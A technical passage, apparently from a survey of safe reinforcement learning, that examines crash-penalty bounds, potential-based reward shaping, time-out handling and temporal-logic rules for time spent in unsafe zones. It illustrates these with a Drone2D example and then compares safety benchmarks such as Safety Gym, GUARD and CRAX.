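The paper also outlines an extension to random dynamics, but its derivation has a gap. An action counts as acceptable if the best policy afterwards has a probability below p of ever reaching an unsafe state. Every other action must lead to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. The resulting formula divides by q·γ^H − p, so q·γ^H must be greater than p. But the paper also states that q cannot exceed p, which would make the divisor negative. In the comparison behind the formula, a larger penalty would then count against the acceptable action more than the risky one.

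The extension can work when there is a clear gap in risk between the two kinds of action, for example when every action carries either less than 1% risk or at least 50%. Drone2D has no such gap, because the risk from a gust rises smoothly as the drone approaches a circle.

### The minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy as safe as possible, whatever the task rewards are. Here "safe" means that the policy minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, which may still be above zero. They consider tasks without discounting in which the agent must eventually reach some terminal state. In the notation used here, their reward for entering an unsafe state is

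R̄ = min{ r_min, (r_min − r_max)·M/κ }

The diameter M is the longest expected time to reach a terminal state, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to reach one. The controllability κ measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. Each pair of policies has a state where their probabilities of a safe ending differ most, and κ is the smallest of these maximum differences over all pairs.

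A policy can gain at most (r_max − r_min)·M in ordinary rewards by being unsafe, and doing so raises its chance of the penalty by at least κ, so the penalty multiplied by κ must exceed that gain. If rewards lie between −1 and 0 and M is 50 steps, the penalty must exceed 50 when κ = 1 and 500 when κ = 0.1. An environment where actions have less influence on safety needs a larger penalty.

The argument works if the range of rewards includes zero, as it does in the paper's algorithm, which starts its estimates of r_min and r_max at zero. It can fail otherwise. For example, if every step has a reward of −1, the formula gives R̄ = −1. An agent two steps from its goal and one step from a hazard would then prefer entering the hazard, for an unsafe reward of −1.1, to reaching the goal, for a total reward of −2.

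The definition of κ also allows it to be zero, which makes the penalty infinite. This happens, for example, when a drone can pass a circle safely on the left or on the right, because two policies that differ only in this choice are equally safe. Comparing the safest policy only with less safe ones would fix this, and the reasoning above would still hold.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any penalty milder than the bound makes the optimal policy unsafe. A task with a single decision is a counterexample. One action leads to the goal and a reward of 1, and the other leads to an unsafe state and a reward of 0, so M = κ = 1 and the formula gives R̄ = −1. If the designer sets the unsafe reward to −0.5 instead, going to the goal is still optimal, so the bound, though sufficient, is not necessary.

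In Drone2D the formula requires a penalty above 10¹³, although 1.5 is enough to outweigh a flight of 100 steps. The required penalty is so large because one policy that eventually ends the episode is to hold position in the corridor until a rare run of gusts pushes the drone into a circle. This takes more than 10¹⁵ steps on average, so the diameter is also more than 10¹⁵ steps.

Since M and κ are hard to measure, the practical algorithm replaces the second term with the lowest value estimate seen so far minus the highest, which in effect sets κ to 1. The penalty then doesn't need to be tuned by hand, but the guarantee no longer holds. The penalty lowers the value estimates of states near the hazard, and those estimates help set the next penalty, so the penalty can keep growing as long as the agent keeps crashing.

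### Why a very large penalty harms learning

The bounds set only a minimum penalty. In a random environment, there is a reason to choose a much larger one, because under any finite penalty an agent will accept some extra risk in exchange for enough reward. With a penalty of 1.5, a drone that can gain 0.005 in reward by taking a shorter route will accept up to 0.33 percentage points of extra collision risk. To make it refuse an extra risk of one in a million for the same gain, the penalty would have to be 5,000.

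But large penalties make returns noisy. Suppose that two routes differ by 0.005 in return and that, during training, the drone collides on 1% of flights along either. Reducing the noise in a route's average return to 0.005 takes about 900 flights with a penalty of 1.5 and about 9 million with a penalty of 150. Large penalties also make it harder for a neural network to estimate values accurately enough to compare safe routes, since a small percentage error near a circle can be larger than every difference between them.

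A large penalty can also stop a learner from practising. For a half-trained drone that crashes on one attempt in five, flying to a goal 10 units away has an expected return of roughly −0.05 − 0.2·P, where P is the penalty. Hovering in place has a return of −0.51 with γ = 0.99. If P is above about 2.3, hovering has the higher return, and a drone that hovers gathers no experience of the route it needs to learn. Thomas et al. and Nangue Tasse et al. both report slower learning with larger penalties in their experiments.

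### Rewarding progress without changing the task

Designers often add rewards for moving in the right direction, so that the agent does not have to find the goal by chance. This practice, called reward shaping, can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent was rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but not penalised for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

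Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), which is any function that assigns a number to each state, and adds to each reward the term

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a step from s to s′. Every optimal policy of the shaped task is then optimal in the original task, and vice versa.

The proof starts from the Bellman equation for Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

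Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ·max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γ·Φ(s′) on the right:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, and its solution is Q* − Φ. Because Φ(s) does not depend on the action, subtracting it does not change the ranking of actions in each state.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, for any added reward without this form, there are environments in which the policies that are optimal with the added reward are not optimal without it. A designer who uses such a reward therefore needs further knowledge of the environment.

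Potential-based shaping therefore affects the speed of learning but not its ideal result. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that it has the same effect as changing the learner's initial value estimates. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, because every state in the shaped task then has a value of zero and there is little left to learn. One of Ng and colleagues' experiments used a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time and otherwise go in a random direction. The potential at each position was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the total reward from there to the goal.

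A distance term has this form only if it rewards the *change* in distance. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with the more direct method of giving the value of Φ as reward at every step. Drone2D's reward uses the direct method, so a drone that stays in the air keeps losing reward.

### Why the potential must be zero where an episode ends

The theorem needs an extra condition when episodes end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping terms over an episode of N steps. Each intermediate potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels, leaving

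shaped return = original return + γᴺ·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does. But the agent's actions determine the final state s_N, so Φ(s_N) can change the best policy unless it is zero.

In Grześ's example, an agent can finish in state g₁ for a reward of 0 or in g₂ for a reward of 100. The potentials are 1,000 at g₁, 10 at g₂ and 0 at the state where the agent chooses between them. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ for g₁ and 100 + 10γ for g₂, so the agent prefers g₁, the worse outcome, whenever γ is above 10/99. Setting both final potentials to zero makes the agent prefer g₂ again.

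*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally subtracts the potential added at the previous step, but nothing subtracts the potential added at the last step. Some newer methods learn the potential from data. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learning does not guarantee that the potential is zero at terminal states, so the programmer must set it to zero there explicitly.

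The condition preserves the original task, including its faults. Suppose a designer adds the potential Φ = −0.01·D to Drone2D, where D is again the distance to the goal. The table shows the undiscounted returns for the two earlier flights, where the crash happens about 8.5 units from the goal.

| Shaping | Complete flight | Crash on the fourth step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.0545 | −0.0189 |
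| Potential, set to zero at every ending | +0.0455 | +0.0811 |
| Potential, left unchanged at a collision | +0.0455 | −0.0039 |

With the correct treatment, the crash still has the higher return, by 0.0356. Its last step earns a shaping reward of 0.085 because the potential rises from −0.085 to zero. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes the same effect in a small task where breaking a decoration ends the episode. The agent earns a shaping reward of about 1 for breaking it, although the designer wanted the agent to avoid this.

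Leaving the potential unchanged at a collision happens to help here, because it acts as a crash penalty of 0.085. But this penalty depends on where the crash happens, and is only 0.01 at one unit from the goal. If the programmer also treats time-outs as endings and leaves the potential unchanged at them, a drone that times out safely 10 units away loses 0.1, so shaping favours the crash near the goal over the safe time-out by 0.09. A separate crash penalty of fixed size is more predictable.

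*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately breaks the condition by keeping non-zero potentials at terminal states. This pushes the agent more strongly towards the goal during exploration, but the shaping is no longer guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

### How repulsion from obstacles creates traps

A designer can also subtract reward when the drone is close to an obstacle. Suppose the drone in Drone2D loses an extra 0.02 per step for each unit by which its distance to the nearest circle falls below 2. The drone then receives this penalty when it flies through the corridor, where the clearance falls to 1.5 units.

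In this example, the goal is at (10.5, 18), beyond the corridor, and the drone is below it. The repulsion begins at about (10.5, 5.7), at the entrance to the corridor. Moving up from there takes the drone closer to both circles, moving sideways takes it closer to one of them, and moving back takes it farther from the goal. If the penalty is above about 0.0012 per unit, every small move lowers the reward, so the point is a local maximum.

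Whether the drone stays at the corridor's mouth depends on its discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99 and no wind, hovering there forever has a total cost of 0.62, while flying through has a total cost of at most about 0.20, including the repulsion, so an optimal agent flies through. With γ = 0.9, flying through lowers ordinary costs by about 0.021 but adds about 0.051 in repulsion, so an optimal agent hovers outside the corridor and never reaches its goal. Even with γ = 0.99, a learner that explores in small steps may settle at the mouth, because it has to accept several worse steps before it finds the benefit of flying through.

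If the designer turns the same repulsion term into a shaping potential, the penalties on the way into the corridor and the rewards on the way out cancel, apart from a small effect of discounting, and the optimal policy has no trap. But by the theorem, the potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so it is no safer than before. A repulsion term can make the optimal policy keep a wider margin only by changing the task, and the trap is a side effect of that change.

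### Why time-outs must not count as terminations

Recording time-outs as terminations biases value estimates even in states where nothing dangerous happens. Pardo and colleagues explain that an agent that does not observe the remaining time receives conflicting targets for the same state, only some of which include the value of the next state, and learns a value close to their average.

The size of the bias is easy to estimate if the agent is equally likely to be in a given state at any step of a T-step episode. One visit in T then ends in a time-out, which has the same effect as multiplying the discount factor by 1 − 1/T. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the true value of surviving is 100, but the learned value is 91 for episodes of 1,000 steps, 67 for 200 steps and 34 for 50 steps.

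When ending the episode deters crashes by cutting off future rewards, this bias weakens the deterrent, by a third in the 200-step case. When rewards are negative, as in Drone2D, the bias understates the total penalty for hovering. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports that correcting the targets significantly improved learning for simulated walking robots, especially those that often reached the time limit.

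Some tasks have a real deadline, and in those the time-out is a termination. Pardo and colleagues recommend giving the agent the remaining time as an input. In one of their tests, a car stuck in a slow queue can wait safely or overtake. Overtaking usually gains ground but has a 10% chance of causing a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is for reaching an exit, and an agent given the remaining time learns to adjust how often it overtakes to the time and distance left. Similarly, a simulated hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before the deadline, because falling afterward would not reduce its reward.

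Shaping potentials need the same distinction. Grześ requires a potential of zero wherever a trajectory stops, including at a time limit, and this is right when the learner counts no value beyond that point. If the learner instead keeps its value estimate at a time-out, that estimate approximates V(s′) − Φ(s′), where V is the value in the original task. The potential in the shaping term then cancels the one in the estimate:

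r + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·( V(s′) − Φ(s′) ) = r + γ·V(s′) − Φ(s)

Setting Φ(s′) to zero only in the shaping term at a time-out would leave an error of −γ·Φ(s′). With the potential −0.01·D, the error is about +0.1 for a drone that times out 10 units from its goal, nearly twice the total penalty for the whole flight. A programmer who corrects the treatment of time-outs must therefore set the potential to zero at collisions and arrivals but leave it unchanged at time-outs.

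## Mathematical definitions of staying too long in an unsafe zone

A drone is allowed to enter some unsafe zones briefly. The rule for such a zone has to define how long is too long, because a phrase such as "leave promptly" can be defined in several ways that allow different flights. In the formulas below, I(t) is again 1 if the drone is inside the zone at step t and 0 otherwise.

### Four rules that sound alike

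A *consecutive limit* permits at most k steps inside in a row. Any k + 1 neighbouring steps must then include at least one outside:

I(t) + I(t+1) + … + I(t+k) ≤ k for every t

The *window limit* defined earlier permits at most k steps in the unsafe zone during any w consecutive steps, whether or not those k steps are in a row. The consecutive limit is the special case w = k + 1.

A *return rule* sets a deadline for leaving and a minimum absence afterwards. If the drone enters at step t, there must be a number j between 1 and k such that

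I(t) = … = I(t+j−1) = 1 and I(t+j) = … = I(t+j+b−1) = 0

Every visit then lasts at most k steps, and the drone stays out for at least b steps after it. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines resilience this way. Its example is a self-driving car that may sometimes have to leave its lane and should then return quickly and stay there. The paper contrasts resilience with a looser rule, stability, under which some absence of b steps has to begin within k steps of the entry. With k = b = 3, a drone that goes in, out, in and then stays out satisfies stability but fails the return rule, because its first absence lasts only one step.

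An *episode allowance* limits the total over an episode of T steps:

I(0) + I(1) + … + I(T−1) ≤ m

A cost budget limits the average over many episodes, whereas this allowance binds each episode separately.

The table applies one example of each rule to five short flights, with 1 for a step inside and 0 for a step outside.

| Flight | At most 2 in a row | At most 2 in any 5 | Out within 2 steps, then out for 3 | At most 3 in total |
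| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0110001000 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0011100000 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 0110100000 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 0101000000 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 1100011000 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Any flight that satisfies this return rule also satisfies the window limit, because a five-step window that overlaps two visits must contain the whole three-step absence between them. Any flight that satisfies the window limit also satisfies the consecutive limit. The episode allowance neither implies the other three rules nor follows from them.

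Engineers studied such limits earlier for control computers, where a processor that runs many tasks sometimes finishes a calculation after its deadline. A control system can often tolerate a few missed deadlines. *Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems* (Bernat, Burns and Llamosí, 2001) gives the exact conditions under which one limit on missed deadlines is stricter than another. *Stability Analysis for Nonlinear Weakly Hard Real-Time Control Systems* (Hertneck, Linsenmayer and Allgöwer, 2020) explains that limiting the average failure rate is not enough, because a rate of at most 10% could mean one failure in every ten tries or 100 failures in a row after 900 successes.

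### The five-step rule in Drone2D

The Drone2D formula is a window limit with k = 1 and w = 5. Rodríguez and colleagues interpret it as a ban on more than one consecutive inside step, which follows from the formula but is weaker. For example, the sequence in, out, in never has two inside steps in a row, but it breaks the formula because it has two inside steps within five.

Of the 32 possible sequences of five steps, the formula permits 6, while a ban on two consecutive steps inside the unsafe zone permits 13. Over a long flight, the drone can spend at most 20% of its time inside under the formula and 50% under the ban. The formula is equivalent to a return rule that requires the drone to leave after one step and stay out for at least four.

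Neither version of the time limit has any effect while the first collision ends the episode, but a designer could change this in two ways. If the circles represent restricted airspace, the designer can let the flight continue after contact and record each step inside a circle as a cost. If they represent solid obstacles, contact should still end the episode, and the window limit should apply to a warning ring around each circle. The drone may then be in a ring on at most one step in five and may never enter a circle.

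The ring must be wide enough that the drone cannot jump over it in one step. In still air, the longest step is 0.5·√2, or about 0.71 units, so a ring 0.75 units wide is enough. It leaves a free lane 1.5 units wide in the corridor. With gusts of up to 0.6, the longest step is 1.1·√2, or about 1.56 units, and rings of that width overlap in the middle of the corridor. A drone flying through at its own top speed of 0.5 units per step would spend about three steps in a row in the overlap. This breaks the rule, so rings wide enough for strong wind close the corridor to ordinary flight.

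### Why the current position is not enough

Suppose the drone reaches a point P beside a circle. On half of its flights, a gust pushed it through the edge of the circle two steps earlier. At P, it can cut through the circle, which takes one step inside and gives a return of 10, or fly around it for a return of 6. The five-step rule lets it cut through only on flights without the earlier gust.

A policy whose only input is the current position has to treat the two cases alike. If it always cuts the corner, it breaks the rule on half of its flights, and if it always flies around, its return is 6. If the policy also receives the time since the drone was last inside, it can cut the corner when the rule permits and achieve an average return of 8 with no violations.

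Under this rule, remembering the last visit mainly helps a policy earn more reward. An action that is safe soon after a visit is also safe long after one, because the drone has more freedom by then. A policy without memory can therefore follow the rule, wherever that is possible, by assuming the shortest time since the last visit that still leaves a safe action. This assumption makes it give up permitted shortcuts.

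### Turning a time limit into a forbidden region

For the five-step rule, the memory can be a single number c, the number of outside steps between the last inside step and the present one, capped at 4 so that c has five possible values. It starts at 4, returns to 0 after an inside step and rises by 1 after an outside step until it reaches the cap. On the sequence in, out, in, c is 4, 0 and 1. The third step breaks the rule because the drone is inside while c is below 4.

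This gives an ordinary forbidden region in a larger state space. Each state is now a pair (s, c), where s is the original state, and the forbidden pairs are

s is in a circle and c < 4

The time limit on s is now a hard constraint on (s, c), so the feasible set and the reachability equation for hard constraints apply unchanged. Adding a record like c to the state is called *state augmentation*.

The other rules need similar counters:

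- For a consecutive limit, c counts the inside steps of the current visit from 0 to k and returns to 0 when the drone leaves. The forbidden pairs are those with the drone inside and c = k.
- For an episode allowance, c counts all inside steps from 0 to m and never returns to 0.
- For a return rule, c counts inside steps during a visit and outside steps after it, which takes k + b values in all.

In Drone2D, the allowance adds little to the feasible set in the larger space. In still air with c = 4, the drone may be inside a circle if it can leave at the next step, which is possible only within about 0.54 units of the edge at the sides of the circle and 0.71 units on its diagonals. Deeper points are infeasible, although the rule permits one step there. With c below 4, every point inside a circle is forbidden, and every point outside is feasible because the drone can hover.

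The allowance also barely shortens the drone's path. With a single step inside, the drone can cut a chord of at most 1.41 units, and the arc around it is only 1.42 units long. Its practical use is to allow for small gusts. If gusts cannot exceed 0.3, a drone that a gust has pushed up to 0.2 units inside can always leave at the next step. But a gust of 0.6 can overpower the drone's own push of 0.5 and keep it inside, so with the wind as printed, the worst-case feasible set remains empty even under the relaxed rule.

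### Writing the rules in temporal logic

*Temporal logic* is a notation for statements about sequences, precise enough for software to check. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines true-or-false statements about single steps with operators for time. The rules here need "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "if … then" (→) and two time operators. G p means that p holds at every step from now on, and X p means that p holds at the next step. Let "in" be the statement that the drone is inside. The hard constraint is

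G ¬in

The ban on two inside steps in a row is

G( in → X ¬in )

The five-step rule is

G( in → X ¬in ∧ XX ¬in ∧ XXX ¬in ∧ XXXX ¬in )

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces the true-or-false statements with inequalities between measured quantities and adds a time interval to each operator. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, use it for a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft. One of their rules has the form G over the interval [T−10, T], and it requires the airspeed to stay within 5% of the commanded value for the last ten seconds of a run. For the drone, let D′ be the distance to the nearest circle's edge, positive outside and negative inside. The five-step rule becomes

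G( D′ ≤ 0 → G[1,4] (D′ > 0) )

where G[1,4] covers the next four steps.

The return rule needs the operator "until". The statement p U[0,k] q means that q becomes true within k steps and that p holds at every step before then. The rule is

G( D′ ≤ 0 → ( D′ ≤ 0 U[0,k] G[0,b−1] (D′ > 0) ) )

The condition before the arrow is essential because it limits the requirement to steps at which the drone is inside the zone. To cover repeated visits, Chen and colleagues suggest applying the part after the arrow alone at every step of an interval. But if the drone is already outside, that part holds only if the drone stays outside for b steps, counting the present one. When b is at least 2, applying it at every step therefore forbids the drone from re-entering during the interval once it has been outside.

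A window limit with larger numbers is awkward to write in this way. For at most 2 inside steps in any 300, a direct formula has to exclude 44,551 combinations of three steps. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add an operator C for this purpose, which requires a statement to hold for at least a given number of steps in an interval. The five-step rule then needs at least four outside steps in every five:

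G C⁴[0,4] (D′ > 0)

They state that ordinary STL cannot express requirements on accumulated time. With fixed-length time steps, however, STL can express them for any finite window by listing the permitted combinations, as the earlier formula for the five-step rule does. The new operator makes the formulas much shorter.

### Scoring how well a flight satisfies a rule

STL also gives each flight a *robustness* score, which is positive if the flight satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. The score of the statement D′ > 0 at one step is D′ itself. "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two scores. Over its interval, "always" takes the smallest score, "eventually" takes the largest, and the operator C with a threshold of n steps takes the nth largest. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, gives the larger score for "and", which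 must be a misprint, since a flight could then pass by satisfying only one of two requirements.

Take a flight of seven steps with these distances from the nearest edge:

0.9, 0.4, −0.2, 0.3, −0.1, 0.8, 1.0

The drone is inside the zone at the third and fifth steps. Under the hard constraint, the flight's score is its smallest distance, −0.2. Under the five-step rule, the score of each five-step window is its fourth-largest distance. The distances in the first window, in descending order, are 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, so its score is −0.1. The other two windows have the same score, so the flight's score is also −0.1. Under the ban on two consecutive steps inside, the score of each neighbouring pair is its larger distance, and the flight's score is the smallest of these, 0.3. The flight therefore fails the printed Drone2D formula by 0.1 and passes the rule about consecutive steps by 0.3.

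The size of the score is the margin for measurement error. If every distance in this flight is wrong by less than 0.1, the errors don't change whether the flight satisfies the five-step rule.

However, the score measures distance and does not depend on how long a violation lasts. A drone that spends four steps of a five-step window 0.1 units inside a circle scores −0.1, the same as one that spends two steps there. For the return rule, Chen and colleagues use a pair of scores in units of time: how long before the deadline the drone left, and how much longer than required it stayed out. If the rule requires the drone to leave within 2 steps and stay out for 3, the first visit in the example scores (1, −2), because the drone left one step early but came back two steps too soon.

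### How the memory grows with the window and the time step

A window limit may need much more memory than a consecutive limit. Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, represent such rules as automata, which are diagrams with one node for each distinct memory and arrows for the permitted next steps. For at most k inside steps in any w, the smallest such diagram has as many nodes as there are ways to choose k items from w:

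w! / ( k!·(w − k)! )

The five-step rule gives 5, as before. A consecutive limit, with w = k + 1, gives k + 1.

Shorter time steps increase both k and w. They also reveal when the drone cuts across a corner of the zone between two longer steps. If each step in Drone2D lasts 0.5 seconds, the five-step rule allows 0.5 seconds inside the zone in any 2.5-second window. The table compares the memory needed for this limit and for a limit of 0.5 consecutive seconds at different step lengths.

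| Step length | Window limit | Memory values for the window limit | Memory values for the consecutive limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 s | 1 in 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.25 s | 2 in 10 | 45 | 3 |
| 0.1 s | 5 in 25 | 53,130 | 6 |
| 0.05 s | 10 in 50 | About 10 billion | 11 |

If the designer shortens the time step to 0.1 seconds but keeps the wording "one step in five", the rule becomes 0.1 seconds in any half second.

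Real specifications can have long windows. Rodríguez and colleagues note that when one requirement involves 0.2 seconds and another involves 20, a shared time step produces a horizon of 100 steps. *Over-approximation of weakly-hard constraints for control systems verification (Extended)* (De Maeyer, Hermanns and Maggio, 2026) gives the example of at most 2 missed deadlines in any 300, for which the smallest automaton has 44,850 nodes. An electrical standard that Chen, Zhang and colleagues discuss limits severe overvoltage to 1.6 milliseconds in any minute. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, this is 16 steps in 600,000, and the automaton would need about 10⁷⁹ nodes.

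A neural network can take as input the times since the last k inside steps, so it does not need a separate entry for each memory value. These times are enough because another inside step is permitted exactly when the oldest of the k steps was at least w steps ago. For the electrical standard, the input is 16 numbers. Storing the whole recent path would take far more, about 600 for a drone with two coordinates and a 300-step window.

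For general STL rules, Bozkurt and colleagues consider it intractable to store past states over long horizons. They instead use an automaton with clocks, so the memory consists of the current places in the automaton and the time on each clock. The number c in Drone2D is a simple clock of this kind that stops at 4.

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) avoids storing any history by adding only the current time to the state. The method first converts the rule into a tube, a set of permitted positions for each time step, chosen so that every path inside the tube satisfies the rule. For the five-step rule, such a tube could include parts of a circle only at times at least five steps apart, and these times would be fixed before the flight. If a gust pushed the drone into the circle at any other time,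 the drone would leave the tube, even if this was its first visit, which the original rule permits.

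## How simulation benchmarks are built and scored

Researchers compare safe learning algorithms on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks with fixed scoring rules. Scores depend on these rules as well as on the algorithm. The same policy may pass on one benchmark and fail on another because the second has shorter time steps or allows less time in unsafe zones.

### Safety Gym

Most current benchmarks for constrained continuous control descend from Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues introduced in 2019. In each task, a simulated robot navigates a cluttered floor to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. The robot is Point, which turns and drives; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which walks on four legs.

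Five kinds of object can be off limits. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through, and pillars are solid. Vases are small blocks that the robot can knock out of place, gremlins move around, and some buttons are the wrong ones to press. In the benchmark tasks, each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so touching two objects at once adds the same cost as touching one. Episodes continue after a violation and always last 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues let the designer choose the cost budget but used 25 in their own experiments, and several later benchmarks kept that number.

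The baselines were PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that ignore costs. They were compared with "Lagrangian" versions, which subtract a weighted cost from the reward and raise the weight while the average cost is over budget. Across the 18 constrained tasks, Lagrangian PPO kept 24% of PPO's return and Lagrangian TRPO kept 33%, with average costs close to the budget of 25 or below it. A third method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), kept 78% of the return but had 59% of PPO's excess cost. Doggo learned to walk well when the algorithm ignored costs, but under the two Lagrangian methods it earned at most 5% of PPO's return.

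### Design choices that change a score

**Solid or crossable obstacles.** A robot can shorten its route by driving through a crossable hazard, so breaking the rule may bring a high return. A solid pillar blocks the shortcut, and its cost comes mainly from the robot brushing against it. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) lets designers choose between the two and add "ghosts", which move slowly towards the robot. In its experiments, replacing eight fixed hazards with eight ghosts raised the cost of unconstrained TRPO for every robot.

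**Binary or graded cost.** A binary cost is the same everywhere inside a region. For round hazards that the robot can cross, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a cost that rises linearly from zero at the edge to its full value at the centre. If the full value is 1, a robot a tenth of the radius in from the edge incurs a cost of 0.1 per step, so it can stay there for 250 steps on a budget of 25. A graded cost helps the learner find the way out, but the total cost no longer shows how many steps were unsafe.

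**Ending the episode.** If the first violation ends the episode, as in Drone2D, the total cost cannot exceed 1. A drone that crashes on every flight would then meet a budget of 25, so the designer has to choose a budget below 1, such as 0.01. Other early endings also lower the total. In CRAX, the episode ends when a walking robot falls over, so a robot that falls early has less time to accumulate cost.

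Safety Gym rearranges the objects at random before every episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising a path. Drone2D always has the same four circles, so a policy trained there may learn routes that work only in that layout.

**Sensors.** Safety Gym's robots use a simplified form of lidar, a sensor that measures distances. Each sensor detects only one kind of object, so the robot's readings are already sorted into goals and hazards. Camera images make the problem much harder. HASARD, a benchmark built on a first-person video game, focuses on them. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the sensor readings with small images, no method learned a useful policy on five of their eight tasks, even without a constraint. On the other three, rewards fell and the methods stayed within the budget less reliably.

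**Time step and episode length.** Because costs add up over steps, halving the time step doubles the cost of the same movement. CRAX applies the same cost budget of 25 to robots with different time steps. If each unsafe step costs 1, a robot with 0.008-second steps can spend 0.2 seconds in violation, while one with 0.05-second steps can spend 1.25 seconds. Episode lengths also differ, so the budget allows violations in 12.5% of the steps in a 200-step task but only 1.25% in a 2,000-step task.

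Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. A longer run gives an algorithm more time to find a good policy but also more time to commit violations, and a score based only on the final policy leaves out violations during training.

### The benchmarks that followed

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on newer software and added robots, camera images and tasks with speed limits. It kept the cost budget of 25 throughout. In the speed-limit tasks, Lagrangian PPO had 98% less cost and 45% less reward than PPO. Navigation among obstacles was harder. On the easier goal task with the Point robot, PPO had a reward of 26.3 and a cost of 48.2. Lagrangian PPO had less than half that reward and still exceeded the budget with a cost of 37.6, while Lagrangian TRPO met the budget with a reward of 19.0.

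Their tables also contain many costs of exactly zero, but often for robots that achieved almost nothing. On the harder goal task with Doggo, seven of the eight constrained algorithms had zero cost and rewards of at most 0.09, compared with 42.0 for PPO. A robot that hardly moves rarely enters a hazard, so a low cost is hard to interpret without the reward.

*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) combines four robots, including a quadrotor drone, with four tasks. The budget is 25 for circling and running, usually 10 for reaching goals among obstacles, and 0.2 for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. If touching a bomb counts as 1, a budget of 0.2 allows an average of one bomb every five episodes.

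For the drone, the best algorithm that met the budget kept 80% of unconstrained TRPO's return when circling, 63% when gathering, 35% when running and 21% when reaching goals. These figures are somewhat flattering because Gronauer tuned the settings separately for each task. The benchmark scores only the final policy, with random exploration switched off, because engineers may train in simulation and move only the finished policy to a robot. Every algorithm violated the constraints at some point during training.

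GUARD has 72 test suites with eight robots, including drones and robot arms. In some tasks the robot chases moving targets or keeps them out of a protected circle. Zhao and colleagues set the budget to zero, but the Lagrangian methods and CPO still struggled to eliminate violations. The paper is inconsistent about methods that correct each action before the robot carries it out. They are better at reducing cost in its overall summary but worst in a closer comparison on four test suites, largely because they failed on complex robots.

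Many of GUARD's comparisons divide each algorithm's cost by TRPO's. A score of 0.1 could mean ten unsafe steps per episode if TRPO has 100, or one unsafe step every ten episodes if TRPO has one per episode. These scores can rank algorithms on a task, but they don't measure how close any algorithm comes to zero cost.

| Benchmark | Robots and tasks | What a violation does | Usual budget per episode |
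| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Gym | Three robots that reach goals, press buttons or push a box | Adds 1 for each unsafe step, and the episode continues | 25 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Adds more robots, speed limits, running and circling | Adds cost for entering hazards, touching objects, crossing walls or speeding | 25 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Four robots that circle, run, gather or reach goals | Adds cost for touching obstacles, leaving the safe zone or speeding | 25, 10 or 0.2 |
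| GUARD | Eight robots that reach, push, chase or defend | Adds cost for touching solid obstacles or entering crossable ones | 0 |
| CRAX | Eight robots and eight tasks | Adds a binary or graded cost, depending on the rule | 25 |

### CRAX

CRAX, released in June 2026, runs the physics and the learning on a graphics processor, so it can run thousands of copies of a task at once. On the same computer, Safety-Gymnasium reached at most 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, while CRAX reached about 340,000 for a humanoid robot and about a million for two simpler robots. Tomilin and colleagues completed their full evaluation in two weeks on one processor and estimate that Safety-Gymnasium would have taken close to a year. As a check, they trained a four-legged robot on closely matched speed-limit tasks in both benchmarks. In each, the reward settled near 3,000 and the cost near 25.

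The benchmark has five types of constraint, on hazards, speed, height, contact and boundaries. Its tasks combine them as follows.

| Task | What the robot does | What has a cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Drives to a series of targets | Touching solid hazards or driving through others |
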